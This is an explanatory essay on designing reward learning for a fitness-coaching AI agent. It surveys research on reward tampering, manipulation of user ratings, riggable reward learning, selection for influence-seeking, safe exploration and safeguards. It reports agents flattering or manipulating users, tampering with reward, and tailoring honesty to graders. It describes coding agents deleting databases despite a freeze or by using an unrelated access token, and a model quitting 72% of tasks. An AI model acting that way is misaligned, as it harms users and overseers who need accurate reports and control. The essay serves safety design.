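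Later ratings won't expose everything, because the agent may have persuaded the user by then. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. The designer therefore also has to check facts that the user couldn't see. A program can compare each of the agent's claims with the records, such as whether it booked the physiotherapist or whether the user's heart rate fell. The designer should also make some test bookings fail, then count how often the agent admits the failure and how often the user gives up on the appointment. This would catch an agent that had learned to talk people out of booking.

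If the agent targets a small group, averages will hide most of the manipulation. For example, if 2% of users are susceptible and the agent manipulates half of them, 1% of all users are affected. A reviewer who reads the conversations of 100 random users then has a 37% chance of seeing no affected users. Reading 300 lowers that chance to 5%. It is more efficient to sample heavily from groups that seem likely to be vulnerable, such as people recovering from an injury or an eating disorder, and to report results for each group separately.

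But the experiment with favorite colors shows that an agent can select users to manipulate based on a trait that no designer would think to check. Reviewers should therefore also search by outcome. They can look for users whose ratings of the agent rose while their pain, sleep or stair-climb times got worse, and read what the agent told them.

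## Keeping the agent from steering how its reward is learned

The outer loop uses ratings and conversations to work out what to reward, so an agent that manipulates what users say can change its future reward as well as the current week's score. For example, if steps are easier to raise than stair-climbing speed, the agent will earn more reward when its user says that steps are what matters.

An agent can steer how its reward is learned if it acts while the system is still learning that reward. A designer could avoid this by settling the reward before switching the agent on, but in Silver and Sutton's design the reward keeps changing for as long as the agent runs.

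### A child who asks for career advice

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The answer becomes the child's reward function. The banker reward is easy to earn and is worth 10, while the doctor reward is worth 1. If the child wants a high reward and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, and has in effect chosen its own reward by choosing whom to ask.

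Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it learns on average. In an unriggable process, that average is the same whatever the agent does. For example, suppose a child learns its reward by asking a parent. If each parent is equally likely to give either of two answers, the child has a 50% chance of each reward whichever parent it asks.

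An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Facts about the world determine the reward, and the agent's experience only provides evidence about those facts:

P(reward | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(reward | world) × P(world | history)

This holds if the child knows that its parents agree but doesn't know on what. Asking either one then reveals a fact that was already settled. If the parents answer independently, the process is unriggable but can still be influenced. The parents will sometimes disagree, and the child's choice of parent then decides the result, even though the child can't tell in advance what that result will be.

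An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. In another example from the paper, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its side loses. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

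Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for any unriggable process they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward after every history, and therefore the same best behavior. The constructed rewards can be strange, though. In the example of the parents who answer independently, if both parents say "banker", the child's reward in one version is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The theorem doesn't imply that an unriggable process will learn a reward anyone would have chosen.

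### Accepting less under every reward

Suppose that asking the mother takes one point off the child's reward, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by either standard. The child gets 9 instead of a possible 10 under the banker reward, and 0 instead of a possible 1 under the doctor reward.

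Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable reward-learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice, where it follows one policy although another would certainly have done better under every candidate reward. A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a sacrifice, but a simple change to the candidate rewards, such as rescaling them, can always produce one.

Their remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent's influence. They illustrate this with an agent told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, which the agent can't change. If the instruction instead refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. If the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing a new message.

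A test of this idea used a small grid where an agent could ask either parent, then collect money (10 points under the banker reward) or a stethoscope (1 point under the doctor reward). The agent lost 0.1 points per move. The counterfactual agent used the reward it would have learned by walking straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Its reward, judged by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
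|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, with even odds | Asked the father, who was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, with even odds | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knew what the mother would say, but it had to walk over and ask before the banker reward counted in full. In the second, it avoided asking because the answer would have left it with the doctor reward. Until it asked, each reward counted for half, so taking the money seemed worth 4.9 points. A fitness agent could do something similar by never asking about knee pain.

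The counterfactual agent has an advantage by definition, because Armstrong and colleagues treated the mother's answer as correct. With real users, somebody has to decide which counterfactual to treat as correct.

### Fixing the fitness agent's goal

Suppose a reward network gives the fitness agent a reward for steps if the user talks mainly about steps, and a reward for stair-climbing speed otherwise. The agent expects to earn 9 points under the steps reward and 4 under the stairs reward. After a neutral opening question, 40% of users talk mainly about steps, so the agent expects 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6 points. If it opens by praising the user's step count, 80% talk mainly about steps, and it expects 8 points. It would still choose the praise if that annoyed users enough to lower its score by a point under both rewards.

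To make this process uninfluenceable, a staff member could interview the user before the agent starts about their goals and trade-offs, such as how much soreness they would accept for a faster climb. The company would then fix the weights. The agent could still change the user's steps and soreness, as it is supposed to, but nothing it said would change how much each counted toward its reward.

A fixed reward can't reflect what the user learns later. If a user discovers in the third month that they love swimming, the agent would still reward walking. A counterfactual reward allows for some change. Each month, the company could use answers from similar people without the agent to estimate what the user would have said in a new interview if they had only had a plain step counter. But those answers would give the group's average rather than this user's wishes.

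A counterfactual reward can also leave out a justified complaint. Suppose the agent's plan injures a user's knee, and the user asks for running to count for less. Without the agent, the user wouldn't have been running or made the request, so the counterfactual reward stays the same. This removes the agent's incentive to steer the user, but it also blocks the kind of correction that Silver and Sutton's safety argument depends on. The interviewer could include knee pain in the original reward, but would have to think of every other important harm too.

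Armstrong and colleagues recognize the conflict. They write that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, and they suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable".

### What an agent gains by changing its reward

Whether an agent has a reason to rig a riggable process depends partly on which reward function it uses to judge the future. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares several designs in a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives reward for rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, but the agent can also reach the function's settings and change them itself.

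| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It adds up the rewards it will receive, including any changes to the reward function | Changes the settings to pay for both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| It judges the future by today's reward and foresees that a new reward would change its behavior | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It judges the future by today's reward and plans as if that reward will never change | Leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |
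| It treats what the user wants as an unknown fact | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

A fitness company could approximate the third design by changing how it scores past data. Suppose that in May the agent persuades a user that steps matter most, and in June the company raises the reward for a thousand steps from one point to two. If the user walks 14,000 steps a day, the agent now receives 28 points a day instead of 14. If training adds up the rewards as the agent received them, it credits the extra 14 points to the persuasion in May. When training scores both months with the same weights, the agent gains nothing from the change in weights, but it still gets credit for any extra walking.

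Among other assumptions, this requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. An app that showed users the weights would break this assumption, since someone who saw that sleep counted triple might go to bed earlier. The agent could then gain from changing the weights even if it judged the results by the old ones.

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that leave the reward function alone but falsify the information it receives. In one version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. This resembles persuading a user to shake the watch. One possible solution is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world, since an agent that knows the watch was shaken has no reason to believe the user walked. This works only if the reward function can read those beliefs accurately.

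### Incentives that appear across updates

An agent that optimizes only its current reward can still come to influence its future rewards if another process selects among agents. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive for a behavior present if the behavior would improve performance, revealed if the training method would teach the behavior given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the agent does it.

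In one test, a learner could cooperate or defect at each step. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so training counted only the immediate reward, which favored defecting. With a basic training method, the learner nearly always defected.

They then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent. None of them had to plan ahead, because those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

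Q-learning, another common method, sometimes cooperated even without the outer loop. Its discount factor was also zero, but it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so cooperating tended to coincide with the reward for having cooperated the previous time. A designer therefore can't rule out long-term influence just by setting the discount factor to zero.

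Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed users' interests and drove some users away. Across 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The result shows that an outer loop can increase a system's influence on its users without any change to what the system is scored on. It doesn't show how often this happens in real products, because the researchers built these effects into the simulation and used a very simple network.

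A fitness company could create the same incentive by releasing eight versions of its agent and keeping the one with the best ratings in the third month. The winner might be the version that lowered users' expectations in the first month. Scoring all the data with the same weights wouldn't prevent this, because the company would still be selecting for the early influence. Silver and Sutton's outer loop could also select for it if the loop keeps whichever rewards lead to satisfied users.

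Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that selection could also shape an agent's motives. An agent might come to seek reward on its current task, or influence over how later versions behave, even if that means less reward now. If developers remove agents that visibly chase reward, the ones left may be those that seek influence, which are harder to notice. The argument is theoretical and concerns idealized agents, but it is a good reason not to treat the disappearance of obvious cheating as proof that the motive is gone.

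Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to another. This nearly eliminated cooperation in the simple tests, except in some small populations with very frequent replacements, but it didn't work well in the recommender. A fitness company could try it by randomly reassigning users to different versions of its agent every week, but it would then struggle to tell which version had caused a slow change, such as a lower resting heart rate.

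### Whether an agent would pursue the reward itself

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent could have a reason to interfere with its reward even if the reward started out perfectly accurate. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number from zero to one for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

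The agent can explain its past rewards by how good the world is or by what number reaches the camera. Both explanations fit all the data so far. If the agent holds a card with "1" on it in front of the camera, it receives a reward of 1, as the second explanation predicts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that the reward signal itself is what matters. The fitness agent would face the same ambiguity if it could write a five into the database that stores its ratings.

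They think such an agent would have an incentive to take control of its reward. Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, goes much further and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe above 35%. The claim that everyone would die depends on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent that plans over the long term in an unknown environment.

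One reply is that training an agent on rewards need not make it want them. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task were to eat pizza, it would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and these may be aimed at eating pizza. By this reasoning, the fitness agent could come to care about stair climbing, or just learn habits that usually earn points, without ever valuing the number in the database.

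This is a good objection to assuming that every trained agent will pursue its reward. However, a note added in 2023 limits the essay to training methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. Silver and Sutton want agents to plan with world models. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward could find one that involves tampering, even if tampering had never been rewarded before.

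There is also some evidence from models that learned by adjusting a policy. For example, versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested tailored their honesty to the grader. That falls well short of seizing control of the grader, but it suggests that the agent's beliefs about its reward can matter even without explicit planning.

A company should deny the agent write access to the ratings database, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. Isolation is already limited in a fitness app, because the agent has to talk to the user, who is part of the system that produces the reward.

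### Rating messages the agent didn't send

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes separating the action an agent takes from the action a person rates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. Training uses that rating only to make the rated action more or less likely.

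Suppose a user would rate an honest message 6 and a flattering one 5, but receiving flattery raises every rating they give that day by 4. In ordinary training, the user rates the message they received, so flattery gets 9, honesty gets 6, and the agent learns to flatter. If the agent instead sends each kind half the time and the user rates a draft chosen independently of the message sent, half the ratings of each kind get the extra 4 points. Honest drafts then average 8 and flattering ones 7, so the agent learns to be honest.

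In general, if every rating given in the same situation shifts by the same amount, the shift cancels out of the average update. Uesato and colleagues also tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D environment. Agents trained with it avoided tampering with their feedback and still did the task well, while ordinary agents tampered with theirs.

But the simulated ratings came from a program that judged each action's long-term value correctly. The proof also assumes that raters can foresee an action's consequences, since the agent picks the action with the highest expected approval. Relying on raters' foresight is close to the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to move beyond.

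The other assumption could fail too. If flattery raises only the ratings of flattering drafts, honest drafts average 6 and flattering ones 7, so the agent learns to flatter after all.

### Treating ratings as evidence

The agent can also treat the user's wishes as unknown and use ratings as evidence about them. Suppose it starts out 50% confident that the user is satisfied. If satisfied users give a rating of five 80% of the time and dissatisfied users do so 20% of the time, a five raises its confidence to 80%. If flattery makes both groups give a five 90% of the time, a five after flattery leaves its confidence at 50%. An agent that accounts for this has no reason to flatter, because flattery would only make the rating less informative.

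The designer has to specify how feedback relates to the user's true wishes, and those percentages depend on it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this relationship from its own data, because it never observes those wishes. If the designer overlooks flattery, the agent will treat a flattered user's rating of five as good evidence. If the designer overestimates how moody users are, the agent may dismiss a sincere complaint. An agent that seeks information may also do so in unpleasant ways, such as questioning the user relentlessly.

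| Remedy | What it assumes | How it could fail in the fitness agent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the future by today's reward | Nothing else in training rewards influence on later rewards | The company keeps the version with the best ratings in the third month |
| Rate messages the agent didn't send | Influence shifts all ratings equally, and raters can foresee results | Flattery raises only the ratings of flattering drafts |
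| Wait before asking for a rating | The agent's influence fades as the results become clear | The user still believes the agent eight weeks later |
| Use independent raters | The agent can't influence the raters, and they know enough about the user | A physiotherapist sees only the agent's own summary |
| Treat the user's wishes as unknown | The designer knows how ratings relate to wishes | The agent dismisses a real complaint as a bad mood |
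| Use a counterfactual reward | The company can predict what users would have wanted without the agent | The user complains of a harm that only the agent could have caused |

Independent raters and delayed ratings suit a fitness company best, because both can use measured results and neither requires a new training method. The physiotherapist should see the raw records and hear from the user directly. The company would still need to check whether the agent was steering its reward.

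Armstrong and colleagues' definition suggests a test. The company could randomly assign new users either to discuss their goals with the agent or to answer a neutral questionnaire, then run the same reward-learning program on both sets of answers. If the average weight on steps is 0.40 in the questionnaire group and 0.62 in the group that talked to the agent, the agent has changed what the program learns. If the weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 across users, about 250 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

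A difference wouldn't prove manipulation, because the agent might have given users accurate information about the benefits of walking. Reviewers would have to read the conversations to find out. In the meantime, the company could use the questionnaire's weights.

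## Correcting the reward before harm becomes irreversible

The outer loop can prevent further harm, but it can't help a user who has already died doing sprints. How well it protects people therefore depends on how much permanent damage an agent does during the correction lag, the time between the start of a harmful behavior and the moment a corrected agent replaces the old one.

### Adding up the lag

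Suppose an agent that works through software takes 200 actions an hour, and a bad reward makes one action in 10,000 an irreversible error. If the correction lag is six hours, the expected number of errors per copy of the agent is

200 × 6 × 1/10,000 = 0.12

A company that runs 10,000 copies with the same reward should expect 1,200 errors, or one every 18 seconds, even though the risk from a single copy may seem tolerable. The first error would almost certainly happen before anyone could report a problem.

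The six hours might break down like this:

| Part of the lag | Hours | Errors across 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 1 | 200 |
| The feedback reaches the company | 0.5 | 100 |
| Staff change the reward | 0.5 | 100 |
| The company retrains, tests and replaces the agent | 4 | 800 |

Retraining takes longest, and halving that time would prevent 400 errors. But pausing every copy as soon as the feedback arrives would prevent 900, and staff could do it without knowing what was wrong with the reward. With that pause in place, the only way to prevent more errors is to notice and report problems sooner, for example with an automatic alarm.

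Restoring an older version can also be quick if the company has practiced it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure that covers the agent's instructions, tools, settings and stored memory. If the memory isn't restored too, an older fitness agent might read the faulty version's notes and continue the same exercise plan.

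The fitness agent acts much more slowly than the software agent, but its harms can take much longer to appear. At three messages a day, 10,000 copies would send 7,500 messages in six hours, and the same error rate would give 0.75 expected errors. If a running plan damages users' knees so gradually that the pain starts after five years, cutting the training cycle from five hours, as at Cursor, to one hour would shorten the lag of just over five years by only four hours. Faster updates can also do damage when feedback is late, because they may overcorrect the reward.

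An earlier warning would help far more. If a regular knee examination revealed the damage after three months, users would spend 95% less time on the harmful plan. If the damage has no early signs, the company has to rely on medical knowledge it had before the agent started.

### Whether people would stop the paperclip maker

Whether people could correct Silver and Sutton's paperclip maker before it used up the Earth's resources depends on how fast production grows. If people become concerned when paperclips take 1% of the world's steel, production can double between six and seven times before paperclips take all of it. That gives people more than six months to act if production doubles every month, but less than a week if it doubles every day. Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions, which would be too slow in both cases.

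The claim is plausible for a factory that grows slowly and visibly, provided the agent doesn't anticipate the correction and try to prevent it. Paperclips are also a favorable example because no single paperclip does permanent damage. Other agents might cause permanent damage with one action, such as releasing a dangerous virus.

Silver and Sutton also set a very late deadline for correcting the reward. A paperclip factory could poison a town's water long before it threatened the planet's resources, so people might meet that deadline and still fail to protect the town.

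### What the natural brake slows down

Silver and Sutton suggest that AI self-improvement would be naturally slowed by how fast an agent can learn from the physical world. This would not limit how fast the agent can act on what it already knows.

| Action | Time to carry it out | Time for harm to appear | Does the brake slow the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a database | Seconds | Minutes | No |
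| Recommend sprints to every user | Seconds | Minutes to days | No |
| Start users on a plan that damages their knees | Seconds | Years | No |
| Test a new drug in patients | Years | Days to years | Yes |

This slowness also delays correction. If it takes two years to learn whether a treatment works, it may take as long to learn that the treatment causes harm. A drug trial is relatively safe because it limits how many people take the drug while researchers wait for the results. A fitness company that gave a new plan to all its users at once would expose all of them to any harm while it waited for evidence.

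### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

Learning by trial and error works well when an agent can recover from its mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory relies on some version of the assumption that it can, such as that no action has permanent effects or that the agent regularly returns to its starting point. This is reasonable for an agent that plays games, since it can start a new one, but not for an agent whose mistakes could permanently damage a user's heart.

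Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked without that assumption. They studied agents that explore thoroughly enough to eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment that a computer could simulate. This standard is lenient, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by making the best of the trap. Even so, they proved that such an agent is certain in the long run either to destroy itself or to lose the ability to do so, which they call incapacitation.

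The proof rests on a lemma that the agent must keep trying everything. If it stops jumping off cliffs, it can't rule out a world that matches everything it has seen so far but where one more jump brings the highest possible reward forever. To do well in that world too, it has to keep jumping. If each jump has at least a probability ε of destroying it, the probability of surviving n jumps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The theorem assumes that nothing in the real world brings near-perfect reward forever, since an agent that found such a thing could stop exploring.

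The result holds for any event the agent remains able to cause, so it applies to killing a user as well as to the agent destroying itself. It doesn't mean that a fitness agent will kill a user, because no company needs its agent to do well in every conceivable world. A designer should accept that the agent will never learn whether some exercise plans work, because trying them would be too dangerous.

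### Asking for help

An agent can learn about a dangerous action without trying it if somebody tells it what to do. In the model Plaut and colleagues use, an agent can ask a mentor, such as a doctor, which action to take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. If every action is 99.99% safe, the agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 actions without a catastrophe.

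"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The paper also gives an algorithm that works under additional assumptions. The mentor's way of choosing must be simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. The mentor's choice in one situation must also be nearly as safe in a similar one, with any added risk limited by how different the two situations are.

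The algorithm learns from the mentor's answers and usually follows what it has learned. It asks the mentor again when the current situation differs too much from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. Over time, the share of decisions it asks about and its total added risk compared with the mentor both fall toward zero.

They may fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for a million decisions, the formulas give about 100,000 questions and an added risk of 0.01 if each situation takes one number to describe, and about 720,000 questions and an added risk of 0.52 if it takes ten. These are upper limits, so the algorithm might do much better in practice, but the guarantee is of little use for a problem as complicated as a person's health.

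The assumption about similar situations is also a problem. Two users can have the same age, weight and resting heart rate even though only one has a dangerous heart condition. The agent would treat them as similar and give both the plan that the doctor approved for the healthy user.

Later papers relax or change parts of this model:

- Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that an agent with a mentor can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, without ever resetting its environment. They consider the algorithm not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are.
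- Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removed the mentor and let the agent do nothing instead. Their agent acts only in fairly familiar situations. They also proved that if every situation is very unfamiliar, the only safe choice is never to act.
- Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, made the agent pessimistic. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a huge loss is possible and hands control to a mentor when its expected reward falls to −1 or below.

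If an agent with the pessimistic design could lose 1,000 points, a 0.2% chance of that loss is enough to make it hand over control. With a large enough possible loss, the agent will never be the first to cause any event that a sufficiently short computer program can recognize. But no computer can run the ideal version of this agent. It would also avoid new actions that happen to be good, and it might build a successor without the same restriction.

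Doing nothing isn't always safe either. If a user reports chest pain during a run, the fitness agent should tell them to stop and call for help. A designer therefore has to choose a safe default for each kind of emergency.

All the methods that use a mentor bring back some human prejudgement, which is worth accepting when actions are irreversible. A measured outcome is better evidence than a doctor's opinion, but it comes too late to protect the patient who was harmed.

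A much simpler version is to tell an agent when to quit. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) with 12 language models in 144 simulated tasks, many involving bank accounts, medical records or door locks. Instructions to quit whenever the agent couldn't rule out harm raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, but the model quit 72% of the tasks. The tasks deliberately left out important information, so quitting was often right, but an agent that quit so often on ordinary requests would be nearly useless.

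### Accidents that happened too fast to correct

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order on the trading firm Knight Capital describes an accident with an ordinary computer program. On August 1, 2012, the firm was using new trading software that a technician had installed on only seven of eight servers. Old code on the eighth sent a flood of unwanted orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

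Things went wrong at every stage of the correction lag. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers later tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old code then started running on those too, and the losses grew.

Recent accidents with AI agents have been smaller but sometimes faster. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live company database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent (Fortune, 2025). The database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent deleted it even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes.

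In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a practice environment when a credential didn't match. It looked for a way around the problem and found an access token in an unrelated file.

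The token could delete live data, and the backups were stored in the same place as the database. Railway, the company that hosted them, gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but immediately carried out deletions requested by software. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to those deletions. It might have made that change sooner, since another customer had asked for help on its support forum after losing data on April 13. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that deletions made by software were permanent.

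In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality show's season weeks before its release. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) says the agent had access to the production server. The broadcaster postponed the premiere. *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* (TechRadar) puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of work.

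None of these accounts traces the accident to a wrong reward. Knight made an installation error, and the agents had access to data they shouldn't have been able to delete. Training may still have contributed, since an agent rewarded for finishing tasks has a reason to work around obstacles instead of asking. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a "compulsion to act" in the models they tested. But even with a perfect outer loop, the first complaint would have come after the PocketOS database was deleted.

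### What the safeguards cost

A sandbox isolates an agent's work so that its mistakes don't reach the real environment. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that a sandbox with automatic undo made work 14.5% slower, adding about 1.8 seconds per operation. *Cordon* (2026), which holds back an agent's changes so that it can cancel them, reports a median undo time of about four milliseconds. These delays are small compared with the benefit of protecting files, but undoing changes can't recall an email or a message telling someone to sprint.

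A backup may not be enough to undo an action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly: someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must already have permission to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring an old file can erase work that a colleague added afterward. An agent should never hold a credential that can delete the backups.

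Asking a person to approve risky actions covers more kinds of harm, but it takes up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded tasks that involved no attack and found that their rules would have required approval about 1.6 times per task. If 10,000 agents each did ten tasks a day, people would have to handle about 157,000 requests a day. At 20 seconds each, that is full-time work for about 110 people, many of whom would probably start clicking "yes" without reading. Deciding which actions need approval is also hard. When one of the researchers, with an AI's help, rated 148 tools by how reversible their effects were, only 75 ratings matched the original list.

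Letting the agent decide whether to ask for confirmation takes less work but is less reliable. In one test from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash carried out an irreversible mass deletion without asking. In another, a $5 million transfer failed only because the account didn't have enough money.

Approval can also protect against bad feedback. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that had done their work correctly but were then told they had made a mistake. Many damaged the work while trying to fix it. This overcorrection fell by about 72% when destructive actions were blocked until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. An outer loop that responds quickly to complaints needs similar protection, because some complaints will be wrong.

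Limits on rate and scale reduce harm even when nobody understands its cause. If the company in the earlier example had released 100 copies of its agent instead of 10,000, it would expect 12 irreversible errors in six hours instead of 1,200. But a rare harm may not show up in a small release. If 100 users try a new exercise plan and none has a serious injury, the injury rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 users without a serious injury.

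Designers can also subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward. In a method called relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, the agent loses points when its actions make it harder to reach situations that would have been within reach if it had done nothing. Suppose ten activities are open to a user, and a torn tendon would rule out four of them. If a sprint plan has a 5% chance of causing that injury, the expected penalty is

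β × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02β

where β is the weight on side effects. If sprinting earns one point more than walking, the agent will choose walking only when β is above 50. A very high β would make the agent avoid almost any lasting change, including some that the user wants. The penalty also depends on predicting the injury, and Krakovna and colleagues tested their method only in small simulated worlds.

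| Safeguard | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 14.5% slower in one test | Messages already sent, physical harm |
| Separate backups | Storage and practice restoring them | Leaked data, physical harm |
| Human approval | About 1.6 requests per task in one test | Harm the reviewer can't foresee |
| Limits on rate and scale | Slower release | Rare harms and harms that take years |
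| Side-effect penalty | A more timid agent | Harm the agent can't predict |

For software agents, separate backups and a delay before permanent deletion are the best value, and they would probably have prevented most of the damage at PocketOS. A fitness company has no comparable way to undo harm to a user's body, so it has to spend more on prevention. It could ask about chest pain, fainting and family history of heart disease before the agent starts, require a clinician's approval before anyone at higher risk does vigorous exercise, and limit how much the agent can increase a user's training each week. The agent should not be able to change these limits, even if users enjoy harder workouts.

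## Protecting people other than the user

In Silver and Sutton's design, the user sets the goal, supplies most of the signals and gives the ratings, so harm to other people lowers the reward only if the user minds it enough to say so. For example, if the five o'clock runs that woke the user's partner move indoors to a treadmill and now wake the downstairs neighbor as well, the neighbor's lost sleep doesn't lower the reward unless the user objects to it.

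This lost sleep is an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither the agent's user nor its operator. So was some of the harm from disinformation in El and Zou's experiments and from divisive posts in Facebook's feed. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned if it accomplishes its operator's goals. Social alignment also covers the system's effects on larger groups, including externalities. The treadmill agent could be perfectly aligned with its user, so more honest ratings and a faster outer loop would not help the neighbor. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment problems typically come from conflicts between individual and group goals, so they are a matter for governance as well as engineering.

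### Charging the agent for outside costs

Suppose that, compared with a walk at lunchtime, the treadmill session is 5 points better for the user, 4 points worse for the partner, and 4 points worse for the neighbor. The three together lose 3 points, but the user gains 5 and so gives a good rating, which leads the outer loop to strengthen the habit. Even a user who minded the partner's loss as much as their own would have a net gain of 1 point if they ignored the neighbor's loss.

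A designer could subtract a penalty equal to the harm to others. The session would then score 5 − 8 = −3, and the agent would suggest the walk. If the session were worth 10 points to the user, it would score 2 and the agent would keep it, which is the better choice for the three people taken together. Economists call a charge like this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. A real tax raises money that could compensate the neighbor, but a penalty in a reward function raises none, so if the agent keeps the session, the neighbor still loses sleep and isn't compensated.

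Somebody also has to measure those 8 points. The user has a reason to report zero, the neighbor has a reason to report 40, and the company can't measure the noise in the neighbor's bedroom. A public authority could set standard point deductions for noise at different hours, though they would be wrong for a neighbor who works nights. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, since deducting 6 points leads to the same choice as deducting 8, but deducting only 4 would leave the treadmill running.

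Some losses to other people or businesses shouldn't reduce the agent's reward. If the agent's advice is so good that its user cancels a gym membership, the gym loses money, but penalizing the agent for that would protect gyms from better competitors.

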